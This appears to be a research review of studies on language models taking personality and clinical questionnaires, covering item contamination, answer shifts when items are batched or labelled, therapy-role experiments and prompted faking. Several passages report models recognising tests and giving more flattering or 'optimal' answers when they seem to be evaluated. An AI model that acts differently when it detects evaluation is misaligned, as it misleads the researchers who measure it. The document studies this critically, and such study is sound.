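The measure for both scoring tasks is the mean absolute error, the average distance in points between the correct score and the model's score. If a model fails to reverse "is reserved" and gives the options 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points instead of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, its errors are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, and the mean absolute error on that item is 2.4. Lower is better, unlike on the other three tasks.

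### What guessing would score

These errors need a comparison with a model that has no idea what it is doing. On a five-point item, the options earn 1 to 5 points in some order. If a model gives each option a random number from 1 to 5, there are 25 equally likely combinations of correct and guessed points. In 5 of them the two numbers match, in 8 they differ by one point, in 6 by two, in 4 by three and in 2 by four. The expected error is therefore

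$$\frac{8 \times 1 + 6 \times 2 + 4 \times 3 + 2 \times 4}{25} = \frac{40}{25} = 1.60$$

For a scale with *K* options, the same count gives $(K^2-1)/(3K)$, which is 1.94 for the six-point scales of the values and moral foundations questionnaires.

The target task needs a separate calculation because the targets are not spread evenly. Han and colleagues asked for the lowest, middle and highest score on each item, which means 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale. A model that picks an option at random misses a target of 1 by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, an average of 2, and it misses a target of 5 by the same average. It misses a target of 3 by 2, 1, 0, 1 or 2 points, an average of 1.2. Averaging over the three targets gives

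$$\frac{2 + 1.2 + 2}{3} \approx 1.73$$

On a six-point scale the figure is 2.17. (The exact middle there is 3.5, which no option earns, and 2.17 is the result if the middle target is 3 or 4.)

### The results

On average, the models named the right trait almost every time, with an F1 of 0.94. They gave the options nearly the right number of points (an error of 0.44) and came close to the target scores (0.45), with both errors about a quarter of what guessing would produce. They were much worse at recalling the wording. Rebuilt items had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real ones, and the models filled in 39% of the keywords. Results differed widely between models.

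| Model | Rebuild (similarity) | Keyword (share right) | Trait (F1) | Option scores (error) | Target score (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 1.34 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 2.29 | 0.60 |
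| Average of all 21 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

GPT-5 did best or tied for best on every task. The Llama models did worst at rebuilding items and scoring options, although they still named most traits correctly. The larger Llama's error of 2.29 on option scores is worse than guessing, so lack of knowledge can't explain it. On the Big Five Inventory its error was 2.25, close to the 2.40 a model would get by listing the points in reverse order for every item. But it hit target scores on that inventory with an error of 0.53, far better than chance, so it must have had fairly accurate information about which end of the scale earned more points. The output format most likely caused its errors in scoring options.

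Han and colleagues report that larger models within a family make smaller errors and name traits more accurately, and they suggest that scaling may amplify contamination. The three GPT-5 models follow this pattern, but the Qwen3 and Llama models do not. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.78 and an option-score error of 1.06, against 0.94 and 0.21 for the 14-billion version. The similarity of the rebuilt items, however, rises with size in every family that includes more than one size, from 0.20 to 0.34 for Qwen3 and from 0.28 to 0.56 for GPT-5. This is what we would expect if larger models memorize more text, although they may also be better at inventing plausible items.

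The inventories differ as well. In the next table, the "Definition" column gives the similarity between each real item and a textbook definition of the trait it measures. Han and colleagues computed this to show what a model could score by writing something generic about the trait. The "Low-end keyword" column gives the share of keywords filled in by a model near the bottom of the ranking (the tenth percentile), which they use as a rough stand-in for a model with little exposure.

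| Inventory | Rebuild | Definition | Keyword | Low-end keyword | Trait | Option scores | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Portrait Values | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Moral Foundations | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Short Dark Triad | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

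Han and colleagues identify the Big Five Inventory and the Portrait Values Questionnaire as the most contaminated, and they attribute this to exposure. They support this with citation counts for a main paper on each inventory: 12,560 for the Big Five Inventory, 7,087 for the Portrait Values Questionnaire, 4,226 for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 3,369 for the Short Dark Triad. The explanation is reasonable, but there are only four data points, and the paper they count for the Big Five Inventory introduced a ten-item short form, not the 44-item version they tested. The models were also better at reconstructing and scoring items from the Short Dark Triad than from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which is cited more.

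A text can be widely available online without a model having memorized it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) makes this point about MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. The paper reports that MMLU's questions are all over the web and separately tests whether models' accuracy falls when the questions are reworded.

### How much of the wording do models remember?

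The models' attempts to reproduce items had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real items, about the same as the 0.32 for the trait definitions. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the models' average was lower than the definitions'. Han and colleagues say that a score near that of the definitions suggests a model has no more than a generic idea of the trait, but they don't apply this to their own averages.

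The appendix reports a second measure, in which GPT-5.2-mini, another OpenAI model, graded each rebuilt item from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar). On the Big Five Inventory, GPT-5 averaged 5.74, so it must have reproduced most of the items nearly word for word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.63, GLM-4.5 3.32 and GPT-5-mini 3.07. The other 17 models averaged 2.02 or lower, around "moderately dissimilar" at best.

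GPT-5's similarity of 0.67 on the same inventory seems too low for its grade, since two nearly identical sentences should score much higher. Perhaps GPT-5 gave the bare phrase while the stored item started with "I see myself as someone who", which would lower the similarity. If so, the similarity figures understate recall in the models that remember the items. The grades don't have this problem, and they still show that most models couldn't reproduce the items.

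Refusals complicate both measures. Han and colleagues dropped every reply in which a model declined the task, including those saying it didn't have the information, and averaged the rest. For some models, very few answers remained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 98.5% of the time on the Big Five Inventory, leaving two answers out of 132. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest similarity in the experiment, 0.95 on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, but that figure comes from three answers out of 96. For Qwen3-14B on the Short Dark Triad, the confidence interval around the average grade extends 25 points either side, even though the scale has only six points.

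A model that refuses to reproduce a test item may still be able to recall its wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never agreed to reproduce items from the Big Five Inventory, yet it filled in 73% of the keywords, more than any model except GPT-5. It may have refused for another reason, such as caution about reproducing published text.

The rebuilding task can also miss knowledge that a model has, because a real item written under the wrong number counts as a failure. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, GPT-5 filled in 81% of the keywords, but its rebuilt items had a similarity of only 0.31 and an average grade of 2.12. It seems to have recalled the wording of the items but not their numbers.

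The keyword task doesn't have that weakness, but it can be partly solved with ordinary English. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), a study that uses the Big Five Inventory, prints the first ten items with their traits. Item 9 is "Is relaxed, handles stress well", and anyone asked to fill in the first adjective would quickly think of "calm" or "relaxed". Item 3, "Does a thorough job", is harder because "good" fits just as well. Removing the adjectives from "is talkative" and "is reserved" makes the two items identical, so even perfect recall of the inventory can't identify which one is being shown.

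Much of the difference between inventories probably comes from how easy the blanks are to guess. The models correctly filled in 57% of the keywords in the Portrait Values Questionnaire but only 34% in the Big Five Inventory. A model near the bottom of the ranking scored 41% on the values questionnaire, where each portrait gives more context around the blank, and 16% on the Big Five Inventory. The models' average gains over that low-ranked model are about equal, at 16 and 18 percentage points. Even the low-ranked model's scores may partly reflect memory, as Han and colleagues acknowledge.

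GPT-5 scored 84% on the Big Five Inventory, and the two Claude models scored 73% and 67%. These scores are too far above those of the weakest models to be explained by guessing. Together with the grades, they are convincing evidence that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can recall the wording of the inventory, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet can recall at least a good part of it. GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.5 fall between these three and most of the other models, which show little sign of recalling items.

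### Recognition without memory

The other three tasks produced the high scores behind the paper's conclusion. Han and colleagues interpret the F1 of 0.94 as showing that models "already know" which construct each item measures. But the prompt includes both the item and the five labels, and the wording of many Big Five items, such as "is talkative", makes the trait obvious.

The baseline of 0.2 is the score a model would get if it ignored the item. A test of contamination needs a different baseline, the score a model would get if it read the item but had never seen the inventory, which might well be about 0.9. The best way to estimate that score would be to ask people with no training in psychology to sort the items, or to give the model unpublished items.

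Qwen3-14B, one of the smaller models, did well on the Big Five Inventory tasks that didn't require reproducing the items, despite recalling very little of their wording. Its rebuilt items averaged a grade of 1.59, and it filled in 21% of the keywords. Yet it named the traits with an F1 of 0.98, gave every option the right number of points in all three runs, and hit the target scores with an error of 0.03. The simpler explanation is that it read the items and worked out the answers, though it could in principle have memorized which trait each item measures without being able to reproduce the item.

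The prompt names the trait, lists the options and mentions reverse scoring, so the model only has to decide whether agreeing with an item indicates more or less of the trait, for example whether a reserved person is more or less extraverted. The models' errors look like mistakes in this step. Sixteen of the 44 items in the Big Five Inventory are reverse-keyed, so a model that never reversed an item but scored the others correctly would have an average error of 16/44 × 2.4 = 0.87. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an error of 0.87 on every run. Its error was 0.00 on the values and moral foundations questionnaires, which have no reverse-keyed items. It seems to have always given more points for more agreement, which requires no knowledge of any particular test.

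The target task is the one most like faking, since the model has to choose an answer that produces a given result. Success seems to depend more on being able to reason in steps before replying than on having memorized the items and the key, which Han and colleagues expected to matter. The eight models with the smallest errors, from 0.10 to 0.29, are the three GPT-5 models, the three Qwen3 models and the two GLM-4.5 models, all of which can reason this way. The other 13 range from 0.35 to 1.21. GPT-4o knew almost perfectly how many points each option earns (an error of 0.10) but missed the targets by 0.77, so it seems to have had trouble applying the scoring rather than recalling it. Qwen3-14B did far better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which remembers much more of the wording. This explanation is tentative, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason in steps, and Han and colleagues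 report the temperature they used but not the reasoning settings.

Miotto and colleagues proposed using unpublished items, which models could not have memorized. A model could still work out what such an item measures by reading it, unless the wording made this less obvious, and a later experiment tried such wording. Han and colleagues' results can't settle how much recall and reading each contribute, but they are compatible with reading accounting for nearly all of the models' performance on the trait and scoring tasks.

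A control group of unpublished items would have helped. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, tested whether two commercial models had memorized a set of published descriptions of places. It gave the models each description along with altered versions of it and checked which one they preferred. Guessing would pick the original 25% of the time. GPT-6 Luna gave the original the highest probability 47.2% of the time, both for the published descriptions and for others that were written for the study and never released. Jev-1.14 preferred the original for 38.5% of the published descriptions and 31.0% of the unpublished ones, a difference small enough to be chance. So the preference came from something in the style of the originals rather than from memory.

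A model may well have memorized the Big Five Inventory even if it hasn't memorized these place descriptions. But the same design would be easy to apply to personality items. Researchers could write 44 new items in the style of the Big Five Inventory, keep them offline, and run the keyword, trait and scoring tasks on both sets. Any advantage for the published items would be a fair estimate of contamination. The trait task leaves little room for such an advantage, since many models already score close to 1 on the published items.

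The five tasks don't include filling in an inventory in the ordinary way, so the experiment doesn't show whether contamination changes trait scores. Han and colleagues' recall figures would help test this, because they separate models that clearly know the wording from models that mostly don't. If exposure shifts scores, the two groups should differ more on the Big Five Inventory than on new items measuring the same traits.

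### Newer models

GPT-5, the strongest model in the experiment, came out in August 2025, and several generations of models have followed. Nobody seems to have repeated the five tasks on them with these inventories. Recall rose with model size in Han and colleagues' data, so newer models may recall more, but this is an extrapolation.

The closest thing to an update is *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), which mainly tests whether models can stand in for survey respondents. The researchers had 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answer as if they were real Lithuanian employees, then compared the results with those employees' actual answers. Because the scales (on attitudes to change, engagement at work and work performance) are public, they also checked whether the models had memorized them. They asked for an item by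 its number, as Han and colleagues did, or showed one item and asked for the next.

Each reply's score was the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the real item, relative to the length of the text. A score of 0.30 or less counted as substantial recall. This is a stricter test than cosine similarity, because a good paraphrase fails it. The open model Qwen3.5-397B had the highest rate of substantial recall, at 4.7%, and 22 of the 37 models had a rate of zero. The GPT-5.4 and Claude models mostly answered that they didn't know. Several Gemini and open models made up a plausible Lithuanian item instead.

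These low figures are weak evidence about recall of the Big Five Inventory, because the test used Lithuanian translations of specialized scales, which very few web pages contain. GLM-5.1's output supports this explanation. It reasoned in English, correctly gave the number of items in the work performance scale and began listing them in the original English, but couldn't produce the Lithuanian text. Recall probably depends heavily on the language and on how often a test appears online, as Han and colleagues suspected from the differences between their inventories, though their data are only in English.

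Unlike Han and colleagues, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked whether recall was related to the answers that models gave. The models that recalled more items did not match the human answers any better or worse (a rank correlation of −0.04). But recall was so rare that it hardly varied between models, so the correlation could reveal little. They also point out that a model might have learned the scales from English sources, which their test would miss.

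Some researchers now change their methods because of contamination. *FATE-5* (2026), which presents a method for adjusting a model's Big Five traits, cites Han and colleagues when noting that questionnaire items may be in the training data. It therefore uses one inventory to train the model and a different one to evaluate it, and it also evaluates the model's conversations. Changing the inventory keeps the model from simply learning the answers to the evaluation items while its traits are being adjusted. It does less about what the model learned earlier, since the second inventory may be on the web too, and a model that can tell that "does a thorough job" is about conscientiousness can also match most other Big Five items to their traits. The conversations are a better safeguard because they contain no items to recognize.

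## The same items shown one at a time or together

Han and colleagues measured what models can say about an inventory when asked, but left open whether that knowledge affects how models answer its items. One way to investigate this is to keep the items the same and vary how easy it is to tell that they come from a test. A single statement such as "is talkative" could come from almost anywhere, but twenty such statements in a row, each with the same five-point scale, are almost certainly a personality test.

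Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, ran an experiment on this contrast. They date their runs to August to December 2023, but the version of Claude 3 Opus they list is dated 29 February 2024, so some runs must have come later. The eight models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

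### One hundred items in batches of one to twenty

The inventory was a 100-item scale from the International Personality Item Pool, a free counterpart to the commercial NEO-PI-R. Salecha and colleagues divided it into batches of between one and 20 items and opened a new session for every batch, so a model never had access to the items or answers of an earlier batch. With one item per prompt, a complete inventory takes 100 separate sessions. With 20 items per prompt it takes five. The instructions resembled those for human respondents, plus a request to reply with exactly as many numbers as there were items. The table shows GPT-4's average scores over 30 runs on a scale from 1 to 5, with the largest change first. (Some changes differ by 0.01 from the gap between the scores because of rounding.)

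| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +0.96 | 1.42 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −0.85 | 1.11 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +0.77 | 1.40 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +0.77 | 1.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.73 | 0.89 |
| Average size of change | | | 0.82 | 1.20 |

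Every trait moved towards the end of the scale that people prefer. The last column divides each change by the standard deviation of that trait in a human population. Extraversion changed least in points, and the gap between it and the other traits is wider in the last column because people differ more on it. A person who started at the human average and rose by 1.2 standard deviations would score higher than about 88% of the population. Volunteers told to make a good impression shift their scores by 0.50 to 0.70 standard deviations, so GPT-4's scores moved nearly twice as far without that instruction.

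That comparison assumes that the single-item scores are honest answers, and it isn't clear that they are. Four of the five lie within about a third of a point of 3, the middle of the scale. A model that always answered 3 or answered at random would score about 3 on every trait. One that agreed with everything would also score roughly 3, because the inventory mixes items keyed in both directions. GPT-4's single-item scores may therefore reflect noncommittal answers more than a modest personality. If so, the move to 20 items produced a self-description rather than distorting an existing one. The transcripts, which Salecha and colleagues have posted, would help settle this by showing whether the individual answers were mostly 3s or a mixture of 2s and 4s.

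They also report that the answers were consistent, which may sound reassuring. Their measure was Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items *k* and with the average correlation *r* between them:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Cronbach's alpha exceeded 0.8 for each trait and 0.93 for all 100 items together, and researchers usually consider 0.7 adequate. But 100 items reach 0.93 with an average correlation between items of only 0.12, because 12 / 12.88 ≈ 0.93. A model that leaned slightly towards the flattering answer on every item, whatever the trait, could produce that figure, so this kind of consistency makes a score reliable in the technical sense but does not make it valid.

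### Eight models, and a change of yardstick

For the comparison between models, Salecha and colleagues used one item against ten, not against 20.

| Model | Average size of change, 1 to 10 items | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
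| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The paper's abstract reports 1.20 for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3, but the first figure comes from 20 items and the second from ten. With the same number of items, the two models' figures are almost equal.

Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models show more bias. This holds within each company's range, but not across companies. Scores shifted more for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, more for Llama 3 than for Llama 2, and more for Claude 3 Opus than for the smaller Haiku. But they shifted less for Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, than for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. The figures at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret than those at the top because they average the size of each trait's change and ignore its direction, so a model whose scores varied only at random would still get a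 number above zero.

### Recognizing a personality survey

Salecha and colleagues also tested whether models could identify where the questions came from. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as coming from a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

A model can do this through ordinary reading, as in Han and colleagues' trait-naming task, without remembering any particular test. Success still shows that the information was available to the models whose scores changed most.

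The researchers suggest that recognition and bias go together. Among the five models with a reported recognition rate, the two that changed most (GPT-4 and Llama 3) were good at recognition, and the two that were poor at it changed less. Claude 3 is a mixed case, since Opus fits the pattern but Haiku changed less than both of the poor recognizers. So few models provide only weak evidence. Larger models are also better at most things, including reading a prompt for clues, and are trained differently from smaller ones, so these differences might explain the pattern instead.

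In a more direct test, Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey and then showed it one item. Its scores moved towards the desirable end by about as much as when it received five items at a time without being told about the survey.

### Why the scores move

When a model answers 20 items in one reply, at least two things change compared with answering one. Write $q_k$ for the *k*th item and $a_k$ for the model's answer to it. In the one-item condition the model produces its answer from

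$$P(a_k \mid q_k)$$

and in the 20-item condition from

$$P(a_k \mid q_1, \dots, q_{20},\ a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}).$$

Showing the items together makes it easier for a model to recognize a personality survey and lets it match new answers to earlier ones. A model that has just answered 4 to a statement about making friends easily can see that answer, which gives it a reason to answer 2 to one about avoiding company. Over a run of such answers, the model can start to respond as a consistent character.

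Consistency alone pushes scores away from the middle, in whichever direction the early answers lean. It could still have produced the pattern in GPT-4's scores by amplifying a lean that was already there, since four of the five traits leaned slightly towards the desirable end even with one item per prompt. It explains extraversion less well, because that score started at exactly 3.00 and rose by 0.73. The model's desirable answers on the other traits would have had to influence its extraversion answers.

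This explanation cannot account for the whole change, because the score also moved when the model saw a single item with a label naming the survey. As in the unlabelled one-item condition, the prompt contained no earlier answers and the model had to produce only one number, so neither consistency with earlier answers nor the difficulty of writing a long list of ratings can have caused that shift. Salecha and colleagues infer that models adjust their answers when they are "under the impression" of being evaluated.

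The result doesn't fully support this inference. The label "Big Five personality survey" identifies the task as a questionnaire, but it also names a topic that is common in the model's training data. The label might lead the model to give answers that make it look good, or it might only elicit the profile that usually accompanies those words. A survey with no consequences is also a weak example of an evaluation. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by attaching other labels to the same item, such as an anonymous opinion poll, a reading exercise or a job interview.

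The labelled item also doesn't show that recognition accounts for the whole effect. GPT-4 could already identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time from five items, yet its average change was 0.71 points with ten items and 0.82 with 20. The change may have kept growing because the model was staying consistent with its earlier answers, or perhaps because of a kind of recognition that a yes-or-no measure misses, such as more certainty about which survey it is. Showing a model all 20 items but asking it to answer only one would keep the clues and remove the earlier answers. An experimenter could also fill in the first ten answers with unflattering ones and see whether the model keeps giving unflattering answers.

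Salecha and colleagues tried the original item order, a shuffle within each trait and a complete shuffle, and found little difference. This is some evidence against a large role for consistency within a trait, because a completely shuffled batch of 20 contains only about four items per trait, which gives a model less to be consistent with than when a trait's items appear together.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, is easier to isolate. If models agreed more as a list got longer, their scores on the desirable traits would rise on positively keyed items and fall on reverse-keyed ones. Salecha and colleagues used negations to make two versions of the inventory, one with only positively keyed items and one with only reverse-keyed items. GPT-4's scores changed by an average of 0.76 points on the positively keyed version, about the same as on the original mixture, and by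 0.37 points on the reverse-keyed version.

These two figures allow a rough split. Let *d* be the part of the change that runs towards desirable answers regardless of keying, and *g* the part that comes from growing agreement, which adds to the first version and subtracts from the second:

$$d + g = 0.76, \qquad d - g = 0.37$$

This gives *d* ≈ 0.57 and *g* ≈ 0.20, so about a quarter of the change on the positive version would come from agreement. The calculation assumes that negating a sentence changes only which answer counts as agreement, which is doubtful. In research with people, reverse-keyed items tend to cluster separately from the positive items meant to measure the same trait. A model may also handle negated sentences such as "I do not make friends easily" less well. Still, if the change were only acquiescence, it should have reversed direction when the items were negated, but it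 only shrank.

The effect changed little in the other checks. It appeared at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 and with hand-written paraphrases of the items, so GPT-4 did not need the exact published wording. This agrees with Han and colleagues' results, in which item recall played a weak role. Salecha and colleagues still suspect that a test's popularity matters, and that the bias may not appear on measures that are rarer in the training data or less tied to social judgement. A brand-new personality inventory could test this, because the effect should appear there if it needs only comprehension but not if it depends on the fame of the Big Five. Salecha and colleagues' experiment used only the Big Five, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

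Salecha and colleagues advise researchers to combine self-report with other kinds of measurement, such as behaviour. Research on values gives this advice some support. Ye and colleagues describe work in which models avoided claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but displayed them when prompted indirectly about particular situations.

### Clinical questionnaires, whole and in pieces

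On a psychiatric questionnaire, looking good means reporting no symptoms. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, gave such questionnaires to ChatGPT (a GPT-5 model), Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0 in December 2025, and added controlled experiments in a July 2026 revision. Each model first played a therapy client. A researcher, as the therapist, asked it open questions about its early "years", fears and failures, and assured it that it could trust the therapist fully. The model then filled in more than 20 standard questionnaires, still as the client, after being told to answer honestly about its own typical experience. The researchers either pasted a whole questionnaire into one message or sent one item per message.

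Salecha and colleagues opened a fresh session for every item, whereas the therapy study asked the items one after another in a conversation. The model in the therapy study could therefore see its earlier answers in both conditions, and the study compared filling in a form with answering a series of questions from a therapist.

The table gives some of the scores for the most deliberate mode of each product. Higher scores mean more symptoms.

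| Questionnaire (maximum) | ChatGPT, item by item | ChatGPT, whole | Grok, item by item | Grok, whole | Gemini, item by item | Gemini, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, GAD-7 (21) | 12 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Worry, PSWQ (80) | 80 | 16 | 27 | 16 | 76 | 80 |
| Postnatal depression, EPDS (30) | 15 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 22 | 16 |
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms, OCI-R (72) | 24 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 65 | 53 |
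| Health anxiety, HAI (54) | 18 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 9 | 43 |

Each of the worry questionnaire's 16 items earns at least one point, so the lowest possible score is 16. On these measures, ChatGPT and Grok showed mild or serious symptoms when they received the items one at a time, and none when they received the whole questionnaire. Khadangi and colleagues report that, when given the whole questionnaire, the two models frequently recognized it, named it and then deliberately gave "optimal" answers. Gemini scored high in both formats on every questionnaire except the one for health anxiety, where it scored 9 item by item and 43 on the whole form. Claude declined to play the client or to answer the questionnaires as if they described an inner life.

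The naming and the low scores are observations, but "deliberately" is an interpretation, and some results in the table don't fit it. In its instant mode, ChatGPT scored 0 on the GAD-7 even item by item, so recognizing the test could not have lowered the score. Grok scored 0 out of 100 on a dissociation scale item by item but 32 on the whole scale, just above the level that suggests a problem in people. In instant mode, ChatGPT's score on a short autism screen rose from 3 to 30 out of 42 when it received the whole screen. The table gives one score per configuration and doesn't show how much scores would vary if the tests were repeated, which could be considerable for tests as changeable as these. The text of the December version also describes ChatGPT's GAD-7 scores as rarely zero, although four of the six in the table are zero.

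The models also took a Big Five inventory, and all three scored relatively low on neuroticism by human standards. But a person with ChatGPT's maximum score on the worry questionnaire should score high on neuroticism. Together, the results suggest that the answers depended on which questionnaire was given.

### A questionnaire that every model could name

The July 2026 revision includes an experiment that bears directly on recognition. Khadangi and colleagues ran 100 sessions with five product versions from the ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini families. Each session contained 13 open questions and two unrelated tasks, followed by the seven GAD-7 items, sent individually. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the model had recognized the last test and could name it. They varied only the interviewer's manner, with 25 sessions for each of four styles:

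| Interviewer's style | Average GAD-7 score (0–21) | Sessions in the human moderate or severe range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, supportive therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| Therapist who asks the model to reframe each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral structured interviewer | 0.04 | 0% |
| Interviewer who invites the model to disclaim feelings | 0.00 | 0% |

The models named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, including one in which the model declined every item. An average of 0.04 is one point in total across 25 sessions. The models' scores still indicated either substantial anxiety or almost none, depending on the tone of the conversation before the questionnaire.

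This weakens the explanation the researchers gave in December. Models clearly recognize the GAD-7 even when it is shown one item at a time, at least by the end, so the item-by-item scores in the earlier table probably don't come from models that failed to recognize the test. The difference between the two formats may have more to do with tone, since a questionnaire pasted in as a block interrupts the therapy session like paperwork, while single questions from the therapist continue it.

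The recognition question came after the seventh item, so a model that could name the GAD-7 then may not have recognized it at the first item, although the standard opening about the last two weeks is distinctive. Every session ended in recognition, so there are no unrecognized tests for comparison. The results show that recognition doesn't guarantee healthy-looking answers, but not whether it makes such answers more likely when the framing stays the same.

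### Playing the patient

Many readers of the therapy study probably thought at first that the models were playing a part. An anonymous commenter in a Hacker News thread, *Psychometric Jailbreaks Reveal Internal Conflict in Frontier Models*, said that a model in this situation is in effect writing the transcript of a therapy session and has to choose a character for the client. The commenter asked whether the researchers had told a model to play a character with defined traits, run the same tests and compared the results.

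Khadangi and colleagues had argued in December that the answers went beyond role-play, because each model kept returning to the same few themes, such as strict training and fear of replacement, and these themes matched the questionnaire scores. In the revision they tested this by counting the themes under different conditions. Asking every question in a fresh chat hardly changed the count (a standardized difference of 0.13, with a confidence interval that includes zero). Requiring the model to write about itself in the third person removed all talk of shame but left the descriptions of training and constraints. They conclude that the models have a stable pattern of self-description, and that the tone of the conversation determines whether the models express it as confession or in technical language.

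These tests concern the stories more than the scores. The themes on the researchers' list include training, evaluation and limits, which a language model would mention in any accurate account of itself, and the questions are about fears, failures and the people who evaluate it. It is therefore not very surprising that the same subjects come up again in a fresh chat. The researchers' summary marks the GAD-7 result as consistent with role-play. The models gave the kind of answer each prompt requested. They scored zero with an interviewer who told them to describe how they function and to avoid clinical language, and they scored high with one who cast them as clients.

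Khadangi and colleagues leave assigning the models other identities to future experiments, so their study still lacks a control much like the one the commenter wanted. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) has a different purpose but includes something close to that control for the Big Five. The researchers created 50 fictional people, each with a chosen level on all five traits, and had nine models answer as those people, using statements from a 100-item set in Goldberg's pool. Because the traits were set in advance, the researchers could check the scores against a known target, which nobody can do when a model answers as itself.

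Each model answered once with the instruction to be honest and once with the instruction to make the best possible impression. The researchers then measured the change with a paired version of Cohen's *d*, which divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes:

$$d_z = \frac{\text{mean change}}{SD\text{ of the changes}}$$

This is different from the human standard deviations that Salecha and colleagues used. Suppose that scores differ between characters with a standard deviation of 1, that the instruction raises each character's score by about 1 point, and that these increases have a standard deviation of 0.25. The change is then 1 standard deviation of the characters' scores, but $d_z$ is 1 / 0.25 = 4. A model that raises every character's score by nearly the same amount gets a very large $d_z$, even though the characters are still ranked correctly.

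On ordinary ratings, the nine models consistently showed large changes. Okada and colleagues then tried a forced-choice format, in which the model marks which of two statements about different traits is more accurate and by how much. They selected 30 pairs whose statements differed in desirability by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale, based on ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored the pairs with a statistical model that, unlike ipsative scoring, allows comparisons between respondents. This format substantially reduced the changes and largely preserved the match with the characters' intended traits, although the balance between the two varied by model.

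The models in this study were told to look good, so the changes in their scores are comparable to those of volunteers asked to fake. In the study by Salecha and colleagues, models' scores shifted in the same direction when the models were only given more items or the name of the survey.

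## Models told that a job or a court case depends on the answers

Nobody tells real job applicants to exaggerate, but they know that an employer will use their answers. This puts them somewhere between models told to make a good impression and models given no reason to. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) put seven models in roughly that position, using prompts that describe what is at stake and leave the model to work out which answers would help. The models were GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral Large 3, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

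### A clinic, a restructuring and two court cases

The researchers measured the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism (manipulating people for long-term gain), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and lack of empathy). The items came from TRAIT, a benchmark of everyday situations based on personality questionnaires. Each item offers four reactions, two typical of someone high on the trait and two of someone low on it. There are about 1,000 items per trait, and the score is the percentage of items on which the model picks a high-trait reaction. A model that picked at random would score about 50%.

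Every model answered the same items under five prompts.

| Condition | What the prompt describes |
|---|---|
| Private self-assessment | Nobody will judge, score or share the answers, and none of them is right or wrong |
| Job, good impression useful | Selection for a post at a leading psychological treatment centre, with answers used to judge suitability and fit |
| Court, good impression useful | A judicial review in which the court considers the person's stability, reliability and readiness for lighter custody |
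| Job, bad impression useful | Selection of a senior leader for a restructuring, who will have to make decisions that hurt employees |
| Court, bad impression useful | A forensic evaluation after a serious incident, which will help decide between harsh custody and treatment on grounds of reduced responsibility |

None of these prompts includes instructions on how to answer. In a further experiment, Popa and colleagues replaced the last two with prompts that did. For the job, they told the model to project a ruthless strategic profile, and for the court case, they told it to appear seriously impaired by simulating severe deficits.

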